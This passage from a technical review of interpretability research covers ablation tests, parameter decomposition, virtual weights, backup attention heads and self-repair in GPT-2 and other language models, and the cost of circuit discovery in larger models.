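Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the set's layer-1 attention outputs at the last position. Under fixed removal of everything outside the set, the model still gave ">" a probability of almost 1, wrongly suggesting that layer-1 attention doesn't matter. Deleting the same outputs lowered the probability to 0.015 in the intact model and to 0.021 under adversarial removal, so in this case only the adversarial test matched the intact model.

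That deletion damaged more than the model's ability to choose the bracket type, however. The model's new top prediction was the end of the document, at under 6%. Deleting the layer-2 attention outputs had a more specific effect. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer identify the right type. The bracket networks behaved similarly when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the top of the stack.

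Subcomponents can also reveal functions spread across several heads. In layer 1, several heads attend to recent tokens. Deleting one query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while deleting any other had little effect. That subcomponent has weight in several heads, so ablating a single head would have removed only part of the function.

### How strict the test should be

Passing an adversarial test is strong evidence that a sub-network is faithful, but failing one is harder to interpret. The search can adjust thousands of subcomponents at once, and with enough steps it may combine tiny effects into a disturbance that would never arise otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that demanding complete robustness could rule out correct decompositions. They have no settled rule for how much robustness to demand, and suggest considering which ablations researchers might realistically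 perform. Any claim that a sub-network is faithful must therefore include the number of search steps, just as it must include the choice of substitute for zero, mean and resample ablation.

VPD has also done poorly in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used it to decompose one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models. They then gave a language model five texts, four that activated one subcomponent and one that activated a different subcomponent, and had it pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 20%. VPD scored 37% in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, so in the two larger models the subcomponents had no theme that the language model could recognise.

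Cao and colleagues also deleted the subcomponents that seemed to affect a chosen feature most. They measured how concentrated the damage was on that feature and divided the result by the same measure for randomly chosen subcomponents. VPD scored between 0.5 and 0.9, so its deletions were no more precise than random ones. Their own method scored between 2.7 and 6.7. It trains subcomponents to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD evaluates them by the model's final output, many layers later. Cao and colleagues had an interest in the outcome and tested only one matrix per model, but scores no better than random are hard to explain by unlucky settings alone.

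### Virtual weights in a one-layer model

In a small enough network, researchers can write out every direct connection and measure each one, whereas parameter decomposition has to learn which parts to remove. Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026.

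They call each such connection a virtual weight, the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. If the source writes the vector d to the stream and the target reads the stream along the vector r, the virtual weight is

w = d · r.

For example, the virtual weight from the input token "IN" to the output token "E" is the product of the vector that represents "IN" and the vector the model uses to compute the score for "E". It is the amount "IN" directly adds to that score in every context.

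The model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues left out layer normalisation, so a virtual weight has the same value on every input. They replaced the MLP's neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few features active at a time. The connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs amount to 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters.

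Training cannot set most of these connections independently. The stream is 256 numbers wide, and the vocabulary alone has 4,096 tokens, so their vectors have to overlap. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and "E" read it along (1, 0), "T" along (0, 1) and "utions" along (0.7, 0.7). To raise the scores of "E" and "T" by 1 each, "IN" could write (1, 1). This would also raise the score of "utions" by 1.4, more than that of either intended token, even though nothing in training favored that connection. Turner and colleagues call a connection through the stream an interference weight if it has no effect on the output or makes it worse.

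### From "IN" to "utions"

For example, the model was trained partly on paper titles in capitals, and it can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token is "IN", and its largest virtual weight is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set.

The model still gets the answer right because several paths contribute to each score. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". All three also score "E" fairly high, so it has the highest total. The strong connection to "utions" does little harm because the other paths lower that token's score.

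To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measure two properties. A weight's effectiveness estimates how far removing it would change the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a).

Here a lists the amount the weight adds to each output token's score, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. The average runs over all positions in a large sample of text. If the weight adds the same amount to every score, the variance is zero, which is correct because the softmax cancels that amount out. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. It is called Fisher effectiveness because it is derived using the Fisher information matrix.

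For a weight w that goes straight to output token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p_j(1 − p_j),

where s is the activation of the source, which for an input token is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. Compare two weights from the same token. A weight of 3 to an output whose probability is one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045 wherever the token occurs. A weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, nearly 18,000 times as much. Size matters less than whether the target was a plausible next token in the first place.

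Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative values. For a weight that goes straight to token j, it equals the average of

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × [1 if j comes next, otherwise 0].

With w = 1, s = 1 and p_j = 0.2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when j does not come next and raises it by 0.865 when it does. The weight therefore helps if j comes next in more than 13.5% of those cases. If j never comes next, the second term is always zero, and any positive weight to j is harmful.

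The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful for this reason. Its effectiveness is also about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were plausible endings in capitals.

### Large weights that do work, and others that cancel

Large virtual weights are not always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the order.

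Sorting by effectiveness doesn't remove all the interference either. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves those weights down the list but leaves other harmful ones near the top. In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed among the moderately effective ones.

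In a feature that detects line breaks in code, attention indicates that the text is code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from firing on those. The feature's largest positive weights from the input come from token positions, but positions also reach it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. This is the same kind of cancellation that can mislead a fixed ablation. A researcher who deleted only one of the contributions might wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

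### Too many weights left to read

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a network a person can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
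| 70% | 0.01 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.07 | 50 million |

Turner and colleagues round the last figure up to 0.1. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 lower than the 8.32 from guessing uniformly among all the tokens. Removing 70% of the weights undoes about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% undoes 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first, instead of the least effective, raises the loss far more at every fraction removed.

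The deepest of these cuts still leaves 50 million weights, about 17 times the model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original parameter count, seriously harms the model. A better measure of importance is unlikely to solve the problem, because 47.6% of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness. Many of those contribute very little, and the researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. But that is still 8 million weights, and finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of compute even in a model this small.

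Scoring weights one at a time may also keep more weights than necessary. If two strong weights cancel each other, removing either one would change the output, so both can rank as effective even though the model could do without the pair.

Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle is the choice of units. Suppose 500 input tokens in capitals each make 500 output tokens in capitals more likely. Describing these connections token by token takes 250,000 weights, but routing them through a single "capitals" unit takes 1,000. A model that looks dense when described in tokens and features might therefore be sparse in units that nobody has found yet.

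Unlike the other ablations in this section, deleting a virtual weight is possible only in the expanded version of the model, because each virtual weight is a product of the model's own matrices. No change to the original parameters would remove the link from "IN" to "utions" without changing other connections.

### Individual weights in sparse models

In a weight-sparse model, the parameters themselves may be readable without any decomposition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write rules for when a weight matters, with modest results across all non-zero weights. They also sorted the weights by how much removing each one changed the loss, which is the magnitude of what Turner and colleagues call its helpfulness. Among high-impact weights, 20–30% in the sparse models had a rule that worked on new text, compared with 0–3% in the dense models.

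The figure for dense models is based on few cases, because hardly any single weight in a dense model has a large effect. In the sample from Pythia-70M, removing any one weight changed the loss by less than 0.0001. This is a difference between the two kinds of model, since each weight has little effect when a function is spread over many of them.

Some of the rules are more precise than a description of the whole neuron would be. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The language model wrote a rule for each weight, and several of these rules distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron for verbs of speech has some weights that activate it on those verbs and others that suppress it on verbs of thought.

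Changing the language model that writes the rules changed the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, but the share was higher for the sparse models than for the dense ones every time. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the figure of 20–30%.

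## Facts, toxic text and names in GPT-2, and how the network compensates

In 2023 and 2024, before weight-sparse models and parameter decomposition, two groups tried with partial success to remove toxic language and chosen facts from GPT-2, an ordinary dense model that writes free text. Earlier work on a simpler behaviour, choosing between two names, had shown that the rest of the network can compensate for an ablation while still processing the same sentence, which is a problem for ablation tests.

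### Cutting 12 edges to reduce toxic text

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing insults and swear words. They treated the network as a graph of 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each node has an edge to every later node, which makes 11,611 edges. Mahale counted 32,491 edges in the same network by treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

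They learned a mask for every edge, as in the mask learning described earlier, but with the opposite goal. A search for a circuit deletes as many edges as it can while preserving a behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for the fewest deletions that would disrupt one. Training minimised

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × (number of edges cut).

The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from web pages. The toxic text came from posts on the message board 4chan that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search started with all edges intact. The researchers increased λ during training so that the search would first find a set of cuts that worked and then drop the unnecessary ones. It ended with 12 cuts with zero ablation, and 84 with mean ablation and a slightly lower α.

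The table compares both versions with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights to lower the loss on ordinary text and raise it on toxic text.

| Measure | Intact | 12 edges cut | 84 edges cut | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the model's text after toxic prompts | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.280 | 0.009 |
| The same, on prompts where the intact model scored above 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.567 | 0.441 | 0.008 |
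| Loss on toxic text | 4.954 | 5.027 | 4.895 | 11.817 |
| Loss on ordinary text | 4.264 | 4.280 | 4.180 | 4.240 |
| Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text | 4.617 | 4.623 | 4.515 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts reduced average toxicity by more than a quarter and hardly affected ordinary text. Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed toxic text.

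The fall from 0.944 to 0.567 on the worst prompts may overstate the effect. The researchers selected those prompts because the intact model's completions had scored above 0.9. If those completions were sampled randomly, the intact model would probably also have scored lower on a second attempt.

Li and colleagues had defined success as a high loss on toxic text, and by that standard the cuts failed. The model still predicted toxic text about as well as before, and slightly better after the 84 cuts. The cuts made the model write less toxic text without removing what it had learned about toxic language. The main comparison also has no random control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on these particular edges.

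### Removing sub-networks tied to facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for the weights that GPT-2 needs for chosen sets of facts. The facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. Each set contained 11 to 40 facts, such as "A cafe is a type of restaurant". The researchers gave the model each sentence without its last word and measured the probability of that word.

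They learned a mask over individual weights by minimising a sum of four terms:

λ₁ × KL(uniform, pruned model) on the chosen facts
+ λ₂ × KL(original model, pruned model) on other facts
+ λ₃ × KL(original model, pruned model) on ordinary text
+ λ₄ × share of weights removed.

The λ₁ term pushes the pruned model towards giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability of being the answer. The next two terms keep its other predictions close to the original model's, and the last keeps the removed sub-network small. The term for other facts was essential, because without it the search damaged the model's predictions for any sentence of this kind.

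The paper reports an average sparsity of 98.6% for WordNet facts in GPT-2 small, meaning that 98.6% of the weights remain and the search removed 1.4%. These percentages cover only the attention and MLP weight matrices in the upper half of the layers, because the researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. The removed weights are a small part of the network, but they number about 600,000, or roughly 40,000 for each of the dozen or so facts in an average WordNet set.

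The main measure is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The table shows how the removal changed perplexity on WordNet facts and ordinary text in GPT-2 small.

| Weights removed | Chosen facts (162 before) | Other facts (73 before) | Ordinary text (38 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-network found by the search | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
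| Random weights, same number | +24 | +15 | +2 |

The average increase in perplexity on the chosen facts ranged from 253% in GPT-2 medium to 5,589% in GPT-2 large. The still larger GPT-2 XL fell in between, so the effect does not consistently grow with size. Most of the 5,589% comes from one set of 12 facts, whose perplexity rose from 109 to about 13,500. In GPT-2 medium, one of the two searches on another set had no effect.

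GPT-2 small predicted the facts poorly even when intact. Its perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the right word. The effect also depended on the wording. When Bayazit and colleagues tested three sets of facts with 20 other phrasings, perplexity rose by only 15% to 28%, whereas it had at least doubled on the same sets with the wording used in the search. They concluded that the suppression carried over because perplexity rose by between 492 and 916, but the intact model's average on those phrasings was about 3,200.

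To see whether the removal affected a different task, the researchers removed a sub-network tied to the facts behind 363 questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five answers per question. They then trained the damaged model in three ways to answer such questions. The table shows accuracy on those 363 questions.

| What training could change | Intact model | Sub-network removed | Random weights removed |
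|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new answer layer | 37.2% | 22.8% | 34.0% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 48.7% | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| All weights | 42.8% | 39.2% | 45.2% |

The average drop was 7.3 percentage points, but most of it came from the first row, where accuracy fell almost to the 20% expected from guessing. The damage was only partly specific to the removed facts. When Bayazit and colleagues removed the sub-network for half of the facts and trained only the answer layer, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on questions about those facts and by 7.1 points on the others.

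They also repeated the search with three seeds on the same facts. The resulting sub-networks had only 3–4% of their weights in common, yet removing any one of them raised perplexity on the facts by an average of 379. Removing all three raised it by 1,984 and also did some damage to other facts. Removing only the weights that all three shared had almost no effect.

Damage to any step of a sequential computation can stop it, so sub-networks with little overlap can each be necessary. It would therefore be wrong to call any one of these sub-networks the place where GPT-2 stores the facts.

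### Two routes that each suffice

If two parallel routes can each produce the right answer, cutting either one alone has no effect, but cutting both destroys the behaviour. A null result from cutting one route therefore does not show that the route was inactive.

In this case, B does the same thing before and after A is cut, whereas in self-repair B changes in response to the cut. B might contribute nothing while A is present and take over once A is gone, so measuring B in the intact network would not show that it can do A's job. Researchers first found this kind of compensation while studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

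### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

In the indirect-object task, the model should continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. They traced the answer backwards through the network and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. The table shows the main groups.

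| Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Second "John" | Signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Pass this signal to the name movers' queries, which steers their attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

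The circuit led to a correct prediction about the full model. If GPT-2 avoids names that have already appeared twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence with "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

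Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three name movers with their averages over sentences containing three different names. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, although removing these heads should have destroyed the behaviour. Other heads had begun to raise the score of "Mary" directly, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

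In the intact network, only four of these heads already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the difference between the two names' scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives these averages:

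| Heads | Intact network | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The model's overall preference for the right name fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop is larger than the 5% that Wang and colleagues found, possibly because the later study used zero ablation and different sentences.

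The documented backup heads increased their combined contribution by 1.11, and the other 133 heads increased theirs by 1.16, so those other heads supplied about half of the direct compensation from attention heads. The negative name movers probably account for some of that half, since they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated.

Wang and colleagues had already recognised that a circuit could score well and still leave out a parallel route. They proposed a test of completeness: remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and check that both lose the same amount. In symbols,

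incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|,

where F is the average logit difference. A circuit that contains only route A will fail when K is route A, because the circuit loses everything while the full model still has route B. Their 26-head circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed one group at a time. But when they searched for the worst K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's whole logit difference of 3.56.

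### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 might have learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

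McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a particular athlete plays. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers resample-ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

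Later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers cut attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's score. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after the cut.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, removing a layer that adds 10 to the answer's score would lower the score by only about 3. The balance between the responses varied with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

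McGrath and colleagues used a small model to show why an ablation test can miss both mechanisms. Let x be a component's output, which normally equals some value u, and let later components add f to it:

y = x + f.

- In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u, and f is u otherwise.
- In erasure, f is always −x.

Setting a component's contribution to zero leaves the output unchanged under both self-repair and erasure. In self-repair, the information still reaches the output because later components replace what was removed. In erasure, later components were already cancelling the contribution, so the information wasn't reaching the output even before the ablation. Measuring the later components before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases.

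Search algorithms that rank components by the damage from removing them can rank important components too low if the network compensates most for their removal. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so the damage still gives some signal of a component's importance.

They could not explain why a network would learn to do this, since nothing removes its layers in normal use. They guess that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate, but did not test this.

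Compensation can also happen inside a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes how the softmax can hide the importance of an attention score. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information, and attention to one is blocked, the softmax shifts all the attention to the other and the head's output stays the same.

### Finding backups after a cut

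A perfectly dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant head in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* introduces a method called CoAx, which removes the known heads first and then looks for others that have become more important. For each remaining head,

growth = (effect of removing it after the known heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact network).

Each effect is twice the effectiveness measure that Turner and colleagues applied to virtual weights. If removing a head has an effect of 0.5 in both cases, its growth is zero, however important it is. A head whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.3 gets a high score.

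The researchers removed GPT-2's three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked where the eight documented backups placed. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution method using only the intact network | 0.665 |
| Best method using only the network without name movers | 0.767 |
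| Correlation with the name movers' activity | 0.93 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states of the network clearly works better than measuring importance in either state alone. But a much simpler method, which checks whether a head tends to be active when the name movers are, does almost as well without removing anything. A high AUC can also still come with mistakes at the top of the ranking, and only four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups.

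The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups much as CoAx does, by removing the name movers and seeing which heads gained influence. The later study therefore built a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact network. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, which makes circularity less of a concern, though correlated activity again came close at 0.955.

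To check that CoAx responds to the particular heads removed, the researchers repeated the test with other heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage from removing them, and in how far the output changed. Removing these sets instead reduced the AUC to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. This shows that general damage to the network does not reveal the name movers' backups.

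To test whether the heads repair the behaviour, the researchers removed the name movers and froze another eight heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the preference for the right name by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for CoAx's top eight and 0.27 for random heads, with large variation between runs.

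This is good evidence that the backups' response helps preserve the answer. Their direct contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice the loss from freezing them, so other components may have compensated for the freezing.

The test is less useful for judging CoAx's choices. Freezing eight heads chosen by correlated activity caused a loss of 1.97. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. The researchers also removed CoAx's eight heads along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The preference for the right name differed by 0.99 on average, only a little better than the 1.24 for random heads. The full set of output probabilities matched more closely.

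CoAx also requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. Beyond the documented backups, its rankings agreed only weakly with freezing tests of individual heads. The rank correlation averaged 0.12 over 12 tests (1 is perfect agreement), although it was positive in 11 of them.

### The same task in a network with two heads

Some of the complexity in GPT-2 may come from everything else that it has learned to do. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small transformers on nothing but the name task. They had no MLPs or layer normalisation, and their residual stream was eight numbers wide. Each input contained three names, and the network had to output the one that appeared only once:

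- John, Mary, Mary → John
- John, Mary, John → Mary

Six names give 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that a network can represent the solution, but not that it can handle new names or sentences.

A network with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Dividing the same number of parameters between two heads raised accuracy to 100%. Adhikari compared the heads' outputs with the directions for the correct name, c, and the wrong name, w. One head's output was closest to c + w, and the other's was closest to c − w. Adding them cancels the wrong name:

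(c + w) + (c − w) = 2c.

The fixed format makes the task much easier than it is for GPT-2. The last of the three names is always the wrong answer, so a head can lower the score of whichever name is in that position without detecting a repetition. When Adhikari gave every name the same vector, the c − w head attended mainly to that position. Networks trained without information about position reached only about 70% accuracy.

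Adhikari inferred these roles from the heads' outputs, attention and weights, without ablating either head in the trained network. Ablating them would be worthwhile because c − w alone puts the right name ahead of the wrong one, so the formula does not explain why the network needs the other head.

Adhikari did make cuts in a second network, which had two layers with one head each. Subtracting the first layer's output from just one of the second head's inputs had these effects:

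| Input without the first layer's output | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | about 93% |
| Keys | about 27% |

The paper's abstract describes the layers as working together mainly through queries and keys, but these results point to queries and values. Loss of information alone can't explain the fall of 100%, because guessing between the two names would still be right half the time. The damaged network must be giving wrong answers systematically. As with other kinds of zero ablation, the cut probably put the head into a state that never arose in training.

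Adhikari argues that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complex than a task requires because those models have to do many tasks at once. The two-head network is consistent with this, but its task is also simpler than GPT-2's, which could also explain its simpler circuit.

Small networks trained on a single task can also be redundant. Tang and colleagues found redundancy in their network for invented symbols, and Sharma and colleagues found it in one of their agreement networks.

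## What carries over to larger models

Researchers can cut any link in a two-layer bracket network and retrain it with new seeds. In models with billions of parameters, they have to estimate most effects instead of measuring them, and a behaviour often has several backup routes.

### The cost of cutting every edge

The number of edges grows faster than the number of components, because each component can send a signal to every later one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and about a million in models such as Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion) in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Cutting edges directly takes one run of the model per edge for each batch of examples, and each run of the larger model needs about 65 times as much computation, so a full search would need roughly 2,000 times as much. Rai and colleagues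 cut edges directly only in GPT-2, on one pair of tasks and with 200 examples instead of their usual 600.

A coarser graph has fewer edges, so searching it takes less computation. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gives all the heads in a layer one shared input, which leaves only 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small. Even so, ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, took 3.4 to 5.9 hours per run on the two models with the fewest edges, and Senthil Kumar did not run it on the other six.

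Studies of larger models therefore estimate most effects from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching. If an edge normally carries the signal a and the substitute is a', the estimated effect of the cut is

(a' − a) × g,

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes as the signal changes. One backward pass through the network gives g for every edge at once.

The estimate assumes that this rate is constant from a to a'. Suppose a later component adds a to the score but never adds more than 1, and that a is 3 and a' is 0. The cut lowers the score by 1, but the estimate is zero because small changes around 3 have no effect, which makes the gradient there zero. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between a' and a. In this example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1,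 which is correct.

Gradient-based estimates such as EAP-IG match direct cuts less closely in real networks. Senthil Kumar compared the two on a simplified GPT-2 graph of 325 edges and found a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. A gradient search can therefore miss edges that direct cuts would find, but researchers can still test the resulting circuit by direct ablation.

Sparse training gives a model fewer edges to begin with, but shifts the computational burden to training. Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse code models, estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. At that ratio, the sparse equivalent of a dense model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They also say that scaling these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while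 keeping them interpretable is an unsolved problem.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Most circuit searches average each edge's estimated effect over all the examples and keep the edges with the highest averages, so they return one circuit even if different examples need different ones. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in Llama-3.1-8B by mixing addition prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity-binding prompts. An entity-binding prompt might put a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in box D.

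The table shows how well circuits containing 5% of the edges performed. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches the model with every edge ablated.

| Examples used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed search finds a circuit that does well on both. This circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, while the remaining 2% are in neither. It is largely the two circuits combined, which can't be seen from its high scores alone.

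Direct cuts in GPT-2 small gave a similar result for the name task and a task about repeated sequences, so gradient estimates do not explain the result. But the mixture does not always give this result. When Rai and colleagues used the simpler gradient method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

Even a single task can mix questions that a model handles with different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the word order, the number of items or the kind of name, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight items scored 0.93 on those questions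 and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Edge overlap supports this only weakly, since the two circuits in those pairs typically shared 45% of their combined edges, compared with about 55% in the other pairs. Some failures may come from a few missing edges in an otherwise similar circuit.

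The finding still matters for ablation tests. If a model uses a concept on a tenth of the examples, removing the concept will barely lower average accuracy, and the researcher may conclude that the model does not use it.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the edges that seem to matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. This cleanly separated different tasks, and it separated the variants in all seven of the hardest pairs. For the remaining pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Circuit size is also a problem in larger models, since 5% of a million edges is 50,000, far too many for a person to inspect.

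### Removing one edge at a time

Even in GPT-2 small, self-repair and backup heads hide the effects of single cuts. Senthil Kumar measured how often a single cut matters in eight models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on four tasks. An edge counted as important if removing it lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In the typical circuit from an unmodified model, no edge met this standard. With 96 prompts, removing an edge had to change at least five answers for the edge to count, and many edges may have had smaller effects.

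Circuit condensation retrains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges with EAP-IG and cuts the lowest-ranked 30%. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the cut model reproduces the original model's output probabilities. If accuracy falls by more than 5 points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut. One run took 20 minutes for GPT-2 small and 17.5 hours for Qwen3-4B.

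The resulting circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average than the best ones found without retraining, and smaller in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model. The table gives the median results after retraining.

| Task | Accuracy with all edges | Circuit cut | Same number of random edges cut | Circuit edges that matter individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 15% |
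| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Completing Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 3% |

Even in these reduced circuits, at least 85% of the edges look dispensable when cut one at a time, although cutting them all together destroys the behaviour. Every edge typically mattered only in circuits of eight edges or fewer.

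Senthil Kumar also cut edges in pairs. In 87% of the strongly interacting pairs, cutting both edges did less damage than the sum of the two single cuts. If two edges backed each other up, cutting both should do more damage than that sum. Most of these pairs therefore look more like successive steps, where the first cut has already stopped the signal.

Retraining seems to remove some of the backup routes instead of mapping them. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for the name task has 24 attention heads, compared with 61 without retraining, and omits three of the eight documented backup heads. An interchange test replaced the signal of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which should make the model predict the other name. This happened on 93% of prompts in the condensed circuit, but on 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2, where other routes probably preserved the original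 answer.

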